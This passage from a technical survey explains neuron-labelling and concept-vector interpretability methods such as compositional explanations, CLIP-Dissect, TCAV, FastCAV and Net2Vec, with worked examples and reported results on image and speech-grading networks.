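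A unit may respond to something that takes several Broden labels to describe. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extend network dissection by searching for logical combinations of labels, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They compute the IoU as before, but use the mask of the whole formula instead of a single concept's.

There are far too many formulas to try every one, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. The search starts with the ten best single concepts, combines each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length.

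"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" tested logical formulas of concepts as labels for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raised that unit's IoU to 0.12, and one of ten raised it to 0.17. The longer formulas showed that the unit responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

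Some of this improvement is automatic. Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score, because the shorter ones remain available. A formula can also raise the ceiling on a unit's score by describing a smaller region. If water covers 5% of the pixels, a unit cannot score above 0.1 for "water", but if only 2% remain after adding "AND NOT blue", the ceiling rises to 0.25. Part of the gain may therefore come from finding a better-sized region.

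Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Among the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, and 10 detected a special case of a Broden concept. The other 28 responded to a visual pattern that Broden has no word for. For example, one unit had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and all three have vertical rails. Someone who read only the formula could easily mistake this unit for a polysemantic one.

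A high IoU does not always accompany correct predictions. In the scene network, units with a higher IoU tended to be active on images that the network classified correctly (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas also adapted the method to a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, using words instead of image regions as concepts. There the correlation was −0.60. The units that were easiest to describe had learned crude shortcuts, such as associating the word "sleeping" with contradiction.

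Beam search can miss the best formula, and nobody knew how often until *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced an algorithm that always finds it. For each partial formula, the algorithm calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that any extension could reach. It discards a formula once its upper limit falls below a score that another formula is certain to reach.

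On Broden, with up to three concepts per formula, beam search and the algorithm returned different formulas for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The difference in IoU was small. Among the affected ResNet units, the mean was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the algorithm.

Two formulas with the same IoU can imply different things about a unit. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't support this. The optimal formula, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", has the same IoU without that implication.

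On Broden, the search that guarantees an optimal result takes about 5,800 seconds per unit, or 34 days for a layer of 512 units processed one at a time. The faster versions of beam search take 100 to 125 seconds per unit, or roughly 15 to 18 hours for the layer. These seem the better choice for most purposes, with the optimal search kept for a few important units.

Another extension covers more than the top 0.5% of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes the IoU separately for several activation ranges, so a unit gets one formula for its strongest responses and others for weaker ones.

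### Replacing the human outlines

All these methods still need someone to outline the concepts in the images. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) removed this requirement in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* by using a segmentation model that accepts free text. The user lists any words of interest, and the model generates the masks.

They compared the results with those from human-annotated masks on a scene network, splitting each unit's activations into five ranges. For the strongest activations, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones. Each score is measured against its own masks, so the higher score doesn't show that the model's labels are better. Only 56% of the concepts in this range matched. Some mismatches were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player", but others were mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled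 vertical tanks as arcade machines.

The advantage is clearer when no suitable annotations exist. For a network that identifies bird species, human masks from the scene collection ADE20K produced labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. That score is excellent by the usual standard, but the label doesn't help explain how the network tells birds apart. La Rosa and Gilpin instead drew masks for bird species, colours and body parts on bird photographs. When 100 participants rated the labels' relevance from 1 to 5, labels from these masks averaged 4.30 and those from ADE20K averaged 1.51.

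### Matching units to words

Methods based on masks work mainly for convolutional networks, whose units have activation maps. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) avoids masks altogether by using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar ones. It works in three steps:

1. For every image i and every concept j in a list of words, compute P_ij = I_i · T_j, the product of CLIP's image vector and text vector. A high value means that the word fits the picture.
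2. Record the unit's average activation on each image.
3. Label the unit with the word whose scores across the images are most similar to the unit's activations.

The user can change the word list without labelling anything, but the method lacks the location information that helps to separate a horse from the grass around it. The labels can also depend on the number of images. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), one unit's label switched between "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles" as the number varied from 100 to 50,000.

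Oikarinen and colleagues compared network dissection with its successors on two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). They measured the correlation between a unit's activation on each image and the presence of the labelled concept, as estimated by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. This measure uses all the images, while the older ratings used only those that activated the unit most. For five of the methods, they also paid crowd workers to mark which images showed the concept.

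| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Crowd workers, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 | – |
| Logical combinations, up to three concepts | 0.140 | 0.047 | – |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.120 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.160 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.195 |

Describe-and-Dissect uses a captioning model to describe the most active image regions and a language model to summarise the captions. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", although this table limits it to one concept. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it fits the whole range of activations, while most other methods focus on the highest. It had an advantage in the automatic test because this version chose its labels with SigLIP, which the test also used, but it came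 first with the crowd workers too.

The comparison puts network dissection at a disadvantage. Oikarinen and colleagues note that Broden lacks the animal species that late units in an ImageNet network respond to, and that network dissection might do better on early layers or scene networks. The transformer units they tested also had no activation maps, so they copied one number to every position, which makes comparing outlines pointless. More generally, all the correlations are low, so even the best single-word labels account for only a small part of a unit's behaviour.

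In 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues replaced the fixed word list with a loop. A language model proposes a concept based on the best-scoring ones so far, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on the pictures becomes the concept's score. For one unit, early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and a later one, "weightlifting", scored higher.

The evaluation of LINE used *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether a unit responds more strongly to generated pictures of its label than to other images. Averaged over six networks, LINE's AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. The evaluation did not include network dissection.

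The benchmark suits LINE unusually well because LINE searches for labels whose generated images activate the unit, and the benchmark tests labels in nearly the same way. Both use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, its score fell but stayed above the other methods' scores.

They also used SigLIP to run a correlation test that needs no generated pictures. LINE came first overall, but Describe-and-Dissect beat it on both scene networks. Describe-and-Dissect also beat CLIP-Dissect on an ImageNet ResNet-50, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues found the opposite with a similar test on the same kind of network. The ranking of the text-based methods evidently depends on details of the evaluation, such as the word list and the sample of units.

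LINE also needs an image generator that can draw the concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect this to be a problem for medical and satellite images, where labels from a small set of expert outlines may still be more reliable.

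## Running TCAV on a class

Network dissection labels every unit of a layer in one run, while TCAV needs a separate run for each combination of concept, layer and class, such as "striped", conv5 and "zebra".

### The procedure

1. Choose a layer.
2. Run the concept examples and the contrast examples through the network, and record the layer's activation vector f(x) for each image x.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of vectors, holding back some examples for testing.
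4. Scale the classifier's weights to length one. The result is the CAV, v.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the held-back examples, and drop the concept if it is near chance.
6. For every image x of the class, compute the conceptual sensitivity. Here h is the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the class's logit, and ∇h is its gradient:

   S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

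7. Report the share of the class's images, X, with a positive sensitivity:

   TCAV score = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

The CAV has to point towards the concept examples. Otherwise, every sensitivity changes sign, and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. The gradients in step 6 don't depend on the concept, so someone testing twenty concepts needs to compute them only once per image and layer. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many sets of random images and discarded concepts whose scores were inconsistent.

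*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends a deeper layer in most cases, but notes that the best choice depends on the concept and the architecture. The accuracies from step 5 help with this choice. In the networks that Kim and colleagues tested, classifiers for colours were accurate at every layer, while those for objects and people improved in later layers. A score at one layer is weak evidence about the score at another. Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers, meaning that adding any vector in the second layer cannot reproduce the effect of adding the CAV in the first. It is safest to report scores for several layers separately.

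### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two activations and the class has five images. The first classifier gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). A second classifier, trained with different random images, gives (0.8, 0.6).

| Image | Gradient of the logit | Sensitivity, CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity, CAV (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.6) | 0.18 | −0.04 |
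| 4 | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| 5 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The two CAVs are only 16 degrees apart, and the mean sensitivity hardly changes, from 0.384 to 0.372. But image 3's sensitivity moves from slightly above zero to slightly below, which alone lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6.

The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so image 2 counts as much as image 1 in the first run, although its sensitivity is 25 times smaller. If the logit did not depend on the concept, every sensitivity would be zero and the score would be 0, which looks like a strong negative influence.

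*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. It divides each sensitivity, S, by its standard error, τ, which measures how much the sensitivity would vary if the CAV were trained on other examples. It then applies the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, to get a value between 0 and 1, and averages Φ(S/τ) over the images. With a standard error of 0.1 for every image, the example gives 0.77 for the first CAV and 0.64 for the second, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.12. The score is steadier, but it still does not measure how much the concept matters, because a tiny sensitivity counts almost fully if its standard error is even tinier.

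### Results on standard image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and its successor Inception V3. Many of the results matched common sense: red mattered for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". The link between "arms" and "dumbbell" is more informative, because an arm is not part of a dumbbell. The network had apparently learned this link from photographs of people lifting weights.

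Other results suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and "ping-pong ball" was associated with one racial group, as an earlier study had found without measuring the effect. Neither network had gender or race among its labels. The influence of race was stronger in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes already had an effect in earlier layers.

These scores were relative, so "female" mattered for "apron" only relative to the contrast concepts. They also don't show that the network makes more mistakes on men in aprons. Testing that would require comparing its accuracy on photographs of men and women in aprons.

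To check that the CAVs represented the intended concepts, Kim and colleagues started from random images and adjusted the pixels until the activations matched a CAV as closely as possible. For knitted fabric, corgis and huskies, the resulting patterns resembled the concept.

Kim and colleagues also made adversarial images, which have small changes designed to fool a network. One set looked like noise and the other like ordinary photographs without zebras, but the network classified both as zebras. The TCAV scores for "striped" were distributed differently on these images than on real zebras, so the network had reached the same answer in a different internal state. The researchers suggest that unusual scores could be used to detect such attacks.

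### Networks that read captions

Nobody knows exactly how much a standard classifier relies on stripes, so Kim and colleagues built a test in which they knew approximately how much a network relied on a concept. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the class. In the others, they replaced the correct caption with a random word, such as "rabbit", with a fixed probability. They trained four networks, each with a different replacement probability.

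A network that relies on captions should do badly on photographs without them, so accuracy on such photographs served as approximate ground truth for how much the network relied on captions. Each class had two CAVs, one trained on the photographs and the other on captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

All four networks recognised cabs well without captions, and the TCAV score for the cab picture was high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the cucumber picture. This is good evidence that TCAV can track changes in what a network relies on. Accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of that reliance, though, because a network might use the caption when there is one and the picture when there isn't.

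TCAV did less well in a similar experiment. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) trained five networks on images of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the images tagged with a letter in a coloured square. They then tested the networks on images with the wrong tag. Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose, most quickly for cucumbers. The TCAV scores were right for the network trained without tags. For the others, they were high for both the objects and the tags, even where the accuracies showed that one mattered much more than the other.

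De Santis and colleagues attribute this to TCAV ignoring the size of the sensitivities, which seems right. If a network uses both the object and the tag, both sensitivities can be positive for nearly every image, whatever their sizes, and both scores will then be close to 1. The paper was presenting a rival method, but this problem follows directly from TCAV's formula. TCAV scores are therefore a poor way to rank two concepts that both have a positive influence.

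### Saliency maps on the same networks

Kim and colleagues used the caption networks to test whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 people online and used two of the networks, one trained with captions that were always right and one with captions that were always random. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they saw four images with their maps, rated on a 10-point scale how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and rated their own confidence.

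People using the maps correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led to the correct answer, the other kind did not.

The result is evidence against these two kinds of saliency map, but it does not show that people do better with TCAV, because no group saw TCAV scores. A later user study, described below, found no benefit from class-level concept scores alone.

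### Grading eye disease

The 2018 paper applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use for diagnosis had high TCAV scores, and a concept irrelevant to the diagnosis had a low one.

For grade 1, a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 also had a fairly high score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

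The score does not fully explain the mistake. It shows that moving towards the aneurysm concept raises the grade 1 logit, which by itself makes grade 1 more likely. The move would favour grade 2 only if it raised the grade 2 logit even more. A better test would use the derivative of the difference between the two logits (grade 2 minus grade 1).

### Faster ways to compute the vector

Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier for every CAV, which is slow when a layer has hundreds of thousands of activations. Many researchers now use the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, which needs no training. *ConEx* (2026) and Visual-TCAV use it, citing a 2019 thesis in which Martin and Weller found it more consistent than classifiers.

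Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtract the mean of all the examples, μ_all, instead of the mean of the negatives. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the overall mean is (n₊μ₊ + n₋μ₋)/(n₊ + n₋), so

μ₊ − μ_all = [n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)] · (μ₊ − μ₋).

The two vectors differ only in length, so they are identical once scaled to length one. In the earlier example with striped images and random photographs, the difference of means was (0.8, 0.6). With equal numbers of each, FastCAV gives (0.4, 0.3), which also scales to (0.8, 0.6). The results for FastCAV therefore also apply to the difference of means.

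Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with a support vector machine (SVM), the usual linear classifier for TCAV, on eight image networks. For each CAV, they used 60 concept images from Broden and 60 random images. The table covers five of the networks and gives averages over concepts for the layer before the output.

| Network | Activations | Time, FastCAV | Time, SVM | Accuracy, FastCAV | Accuracy, SVM |
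|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100,352 | 0.3 s | 13.8 s | 98% | 98% |
| ViT-B/16 | 151,296 | 1.0 s | 50.5 s | 87% | 85% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 196,608 | 1.4 s | 45.7 s | 96% | 98% |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 1,049,600 | 6.1 s | 252.2 s | 93% | 95% |
| RegNetY | 1,064,448 | 6.1 s | 312.4 s | 97% | 98% |

On average, FastCAV was 46 times faster than the SVM, with similar accuracy. Its vectors also changed less when the random images changed. The time saved matters little for a single CAV, but Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 per concept to check that a result was consistent. For ResNet50, training 500 CAVs takes almost two hours with the SVM and two and a half minutes with FastCAV.

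Ridge regression is another alternative. In a second, smaller comparison, it was roughly 20 to 56 times slower than FastCAV, but it still took at most about two seconds per CAV and was more accurate on six of the eight networks. All the methods ran much faster in this comparison than in the first, so the ratios are more reliable than the times in seconds.

FastCAV can fail when the activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The means of the two groups may then lie close together compared with the spread of the examples, even though a flat boundary could separate the groups. In one layer of ViT-B/16, the SVM reached 95% accuracy for a concept and FastCAV only 55%. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of the CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of these. The held-out test in step 5 will reveal a failure, and the analyst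 can then train a classifier instead.

Computing concept vectors faster is useful only if they lead to the same conclusions. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated some of the GoogLeNet tests with both methods and got similar TCAV scores. For "ladybug", both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged", especially in later layers. The researchers suggest that "striped" mattered because many ladybug photographs show blades of grass. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it's easy to think of an explanation for almost any high score.

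The FastCAV paper also uses its method for an analysis that would have been too slow before. It trains a ResNet50 from scratch and, after each of the 90 passes through the training data, computes CAVs for Broden's textures at four depths with 100 sets of random images. The CAVs' accuracy rose during training and jumped at the same points as the network's accuracy. Textures were easiest to detect in the early and middle layers.

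### Explaining a single input

A TCAV score describes a class, but a doctor or an engineer often wants to know why the network gave one particular answer. The sensitivity S(x) is computed for a single image, but it measures only the effect of a very small step along the concept direction. It does not depend directly on how much of the concept the image contains.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, proposed Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), which measures the effect of a larger change. It compares the image with a baseline, such as a black image, and adds up the sensitivities along the path between their activations. The simplest baseline is the image's own activation vector a with some amount λ of the CAV removed. In that case, the sum reduces to

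ICS = h(a) − h(a − λv),

where h is now the probability of the class. If removing the concept lowers the probability of "zebra" from 0.9 to 0.6, the ICS is 0.3. Averaging over many images gives a score for the class that takes size into account.

One test used a network that classified bars as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to the correct answer, and the network was right on every test image. TCAV still found a significant influence of colour in two of the three layers. The ICS for colour was close to zero, while for orientation it was around 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

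The difference also appeared in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. For the class "basketball", the TCAV scores were 1 for the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey, 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender. With ICS, the ball had the largest influence, followed by the hoop and then the floor and jersey. The ICS values for race and gender were no different from those of meaningless vectors. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the network is unbiased. The results also depend on the choice of baseline.

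The next experiment tested whether the explanations helped people. In it, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners were asked to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra".

| Information given | Participants | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the network | 27 | 69% |
| The same, plus concept scores for the class | 28 | 65% |
| The same, plus concept scores for each picture | 23 | 82% |

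The scores for each picture clearly helped, but those for the class did not. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the task favoured explanations of single pictures. On the 11 pictures that the network got wrong, where an explanation would be most useful, the improvement was only from 68% to 74% and was not statistically significant.

Neither TCAV nor ICS shows where a concept is in the picture. De Santis and colleagues add this in Visual-TCAV, which works on convolutional networks:

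1. Compute the difference of means and average it over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel.
2. Multiply each channel's activation map by its weight and add up the maps. High values show where the network detects the concept.
3. Calculate how much each activation contributed to the class's logit, compared with a baseline in which the whole layer is zero.
4. Add up the positive contributions, giving more weight to channels and positions that match the concept.

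In one example, a network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. The contributions of different concepts should not be added, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" share activations.

In the experiment with tagged images, Visual-TCAV tracked the accuracies more closely than TCAV did. It also gave the letter on the zebra images a contribution of almost zero in the network trained only on tagged images. This was correct, because the network had learned to answer "zebra" whenever the other two tags were missing.

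### Beyond image classifiers

TCAV needs only activations, examples and an output with a gradient, so it also works on networks that don't choose among fixed classes. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, applied the idea to models that give text answers to questions about images. They used the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant" instead of a logit. They tested tens of thousands of words as concepts and used a separate image-text model to estimate how well each word fitted each image. They also averaged the sensitivities instead of counting the positive ones.

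The method was tested on models trained on simple synthetic images. Its concept scores were compared with the changes in the models' outputs when a feature, such as shape or colour, was altered. The correlation was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed for the other two pairs, top versus bottom and left versus right.

In a harder test, one feature was evidence against an answer during training but tended to appear with that answer in the images used for the analysis. The method got the direction of the feature's effect right in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated features with the model's answers. This is good evidence that derivatives contain information about a model that its answers alone do not, at least for simple features.

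Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, studied two networks that grade spoken English. One, based on BERT, received only a transcript, while the other, based on the speech recogniser Whisper, also received the audio. The concepts were groups of speakers, such as women or native speakers of Dutch. The output was a grade, so they measured how closely the CAV aligned with the gradient of the grade. The table shows this alignment as a cosine similarity, where zero means no influence.

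| Concept | BERT: accuracy | BERT: alignment | Whisper: accuracy | Whisper: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A2 or above | 87.4% | 0.54 | 91.8% | 0.17 |
| Native speaker of Dutch | 65.6% | 0.48 | 88.5% | 0.04 |
| Female | 51.8% | −0.11 | 85.0% | −0.02 |

The BERT figures come from a late layer with 20 activations, and the Whisper figures from a layer with 2,048. A linear classifier could decode gender and native language from the Whisper layer quite well, but these concepts had almost no effect on the grade. In the BERT layer, Dutch was harder to decode but had a much larger effect. This effect isn't necessarily unfair, because human examiners also graded the Dutch speakers 0.82 points higher on a six-point scale.

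The difference in size makes the two networks hard to compare. Labroo and colleagues measured accuracy on the same speakers they used to train the classifiers, which favours the layer with more activations. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.22 with 20 activations, but only ±0.02 with 2,048, so the −0.11 for women in the BERT layer could easily be chance. Comparisons within one layer are safer. In the Whisper layer, proficiency had about four times the alignment of Dutch.

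## Choosing between single units, directions and learned features

Network dissection attaches a concept to one unit, while TCAV attaches it to a direction that can involve every activation in the layer. The right description varies by network because it depends on how training has distributed the concepts among the units.

### Rotating a layer

Earlier research had found that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If that were true in general, the lamp unit in conv5 would not be special, since most directions in activation space would match some concept.

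Bau and colleagues tested this on the AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. They replaced the 256 units of conv5 with 256 random weighted combinations of those units. The weights formed a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the activation space without changing any length or angle, so the layer's original activations f(x) became Qf(x).

Rotating a layer's activations f(x) by an orthogonal matrix Q loses no information, because the transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation. If the rest of the network, g, first applies Qᵀ, it computes g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), so the output for every image stays the same. Yet Bau and colleagues found 80% fewer unique detectors when they applied network dissection to the rotated layer. They also tried partial rotations, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased.

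An example with two units shows why. Suppose one responds to lamps and the other to chairs. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the first new unit is 0.71 × lamp + 0.71 × chair, and the second is 0.71 × chair − 0.71 × lamp. The first responds to both objects, so its activation overlaps less well with the outline of either one. A random rotation of conv5 mixes 256 units in this way.

Training aligned individual units with nameable concepts far more often than chance would. A likely reason is that the network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, but not to other directions.

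The experiment compared single units with random directions, so it doesn't show that each concept corresponds to a single unit. A direction learned from examples might match a concept better than either. Bau and colleagues themselves expected many concepts to align with a combination of several units.

TCAV cannot detect the special role of individual units. If the CAV v is a difference of means, rotating the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix Q turns v into Qv and the gradient ∇h into Q∇h. Their dot product is (Qv)·(Q∇h) = v·∇h, so every sensitivity and TCAV score stays the same.

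### How many units a concept needs

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single units with learned combinations of units. They reasoned that a layer usually has far fewer units than the network has concepts to represent, so at least some concepts must share units.

Their method combines pixel labels with directions. For each Broden concept, it learns one weight w_k per unit. With m_k equal to 1 where unit k exceeds its dissection threshold and 0 elsewhere, it marks every pixel where

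Σₖ w_k m_k > 0.

A single unit is a direction with only one nonzero weight. Fong and Vedaldi chose the best single unit and the best weights on training images, then compared them on other images, so the extra weights could also hurt performance by overfitting. They ran a similar comparison for classifying whether an image contains the concept.

The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

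| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it in the image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

For some colours, combinations did up to four times as well as single units. Most of the exceptions are weak evidence for single units. In outlining, the exceptions were mainly concepts that had few training images or whose objects covered less than 1% of the picture. In detection at conv5, 103 of the 133 exceptions had at most 20 positive examples.

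The combinations did not have to be large. Outlining worked best with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Later work has used *Net2Vec* with 16 units as a baseline, for example *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023). The units that did well alone also tended to get large weights. At conv5, this correlation was statistically significant for 82% of the concepts, so a unit's label is more often incomplete than wrong.

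Individual units also contributed to several concepts. One conv5 unit seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals and helped to outline sheep, horses and cows.

In self-supervised networks, combinations of units improved performance five- to sixfold over single units, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained on labels. Self-supervised networks may therefore represent objects quite well but spread each one over more units, which could explain the earlier finding that network dissection detects few objects in them.

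### Faults of directions

Directions have their own problems, and several can occur even when the concept classifier is accurate. Nicolson and colleagues studied three of them using Elements, a set of synthetic images containing small objects of known colour, shape and texture. They defined the classes by these properties, so they knew which concepts an accurate network had to use.

The first problem is the inconsistency between layers mentioned earlier. Two vectors, v₁ in one layer and v₂ in a later one, have the same effect only if f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input, where a is the earlier layer's activations and f computes the later layer's activations from them. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires f to be a linear function plus one that repeats with period v₁, and a real network is very unlikely to have that form. CAVs from two layers therefore test somewhat different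 versions of a concept.

TCAV scores for the same class and concept can contradict each other between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured this consistency as |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score was above the average for random CAVs. The measure is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on an ImageNet classifier. But it was 0.5 or lower for 23% of class-concept pairs on Elements and 14% on ImageNet, which means that for these pairs at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side from the rest.

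Entanglement is a different problem, in which the vector for one concept also contains another. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. Colour and shape were unrelated in the first, only triangles could be red in the second, and red and triangle always occurred together in the third. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs rose with each version, and in the third it was almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept.

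In the second version, red also got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images and so probably did not use colour. That is plausible, but perfect accuracy doesn't rule out the use of colour. Since every red object in this dataset is a triangle, a network could treat red as additional evidence for a triangle without making mistakes. The TCAV score also cannot show whether the network uses red or the CAV for red partly represents "triangle". An analyst can at least use a table of cosine similarities between all the CAVs to see which concepts to treat with caution.

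CAVs can also depend on location. One can check this by reshaping a CAV into the layer's grid and computing the length of the weight vector at each position, which Nicolson and colleagues call the spatial norm. If the spatial norms are much larger on the left of the grid, the CAV mostly measures the concept on the left. Unevenness in individual CAVs can cancel out in the average over repeated training runs, so it is best to inspect both.

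This dependence can be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for stripes on the right often did no better than random CAVs. The network's response to stripes therefore depended on their position, which is part of the class definition.

### When the classifier follows the noise

The weights that best separate two groups of examples need not point the way the activations move when the concept appears.

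Suppose a layer has two activations. The concept raises the first by 1, and image brightness adds the same random amount to both. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes the brightness and leaves the concept, so the ideal classifier has weights (1, −1). But adding the concept to an image moves the activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the direction of those weights.

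If a class's logit depends only on the second activation, with a gradient of (0, −1), the concept has no effect on that logit. The classifier's CAV still gives a sensitivity of 0.71 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such unrelated signals distractors. Their remedy, the pattern-based CAV, uses regression to predict each activation from the concept label, rather than the label from the activations. With two groups of examples, the result is the difference between the groups' mean activations. In the example, brightness averages out over many images, which leaves (1, 0) and a sensitivity of zero. The difference of means, which other researchers adopted for its speed, is therefore also the better estimate of the concept's direction.

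Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and treated the change in activations as the concept's true direction. They used three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network. The difference of means was consistently closer to the true direction than the weights of an SVM were, but the SVM separated the examples better. Held-out accuracy, the usual check on a CAV, can therefore be higher for a vector that is further from the true direction.

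This test suits the remedy, because averaging the changes over many pairs also computes a difference of means. In another test, which did not favor the remedy in this way, Pahde and colleagues generated ten classes of cartoon-like birds, each defined by a single part, such as a wing or beak, so the networks had to use that part. They measured how far the TCAV score for the defining part was from 0.5, the value they expected for an irrelevant concept. In VGG16 and EfficientNet, the difference of means reached the maximum distance, but CAVs from classifiers did not. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum.

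They also retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity to an unwanted concept. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that a heatmap method attributed to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based CAV, but only to 55% with the SVM-based CAV. In the other two networks, the share hardly changed with either CAV.

The difference of means removes only signals that vary independently of the concept, so if the striped examples have fabric in common, the resulting direction would still include it. Pahde and colleagues also recommend keeping the classifier for detecting whether a concept is present, because its weights do that best.

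### Concepts without a straight boundary

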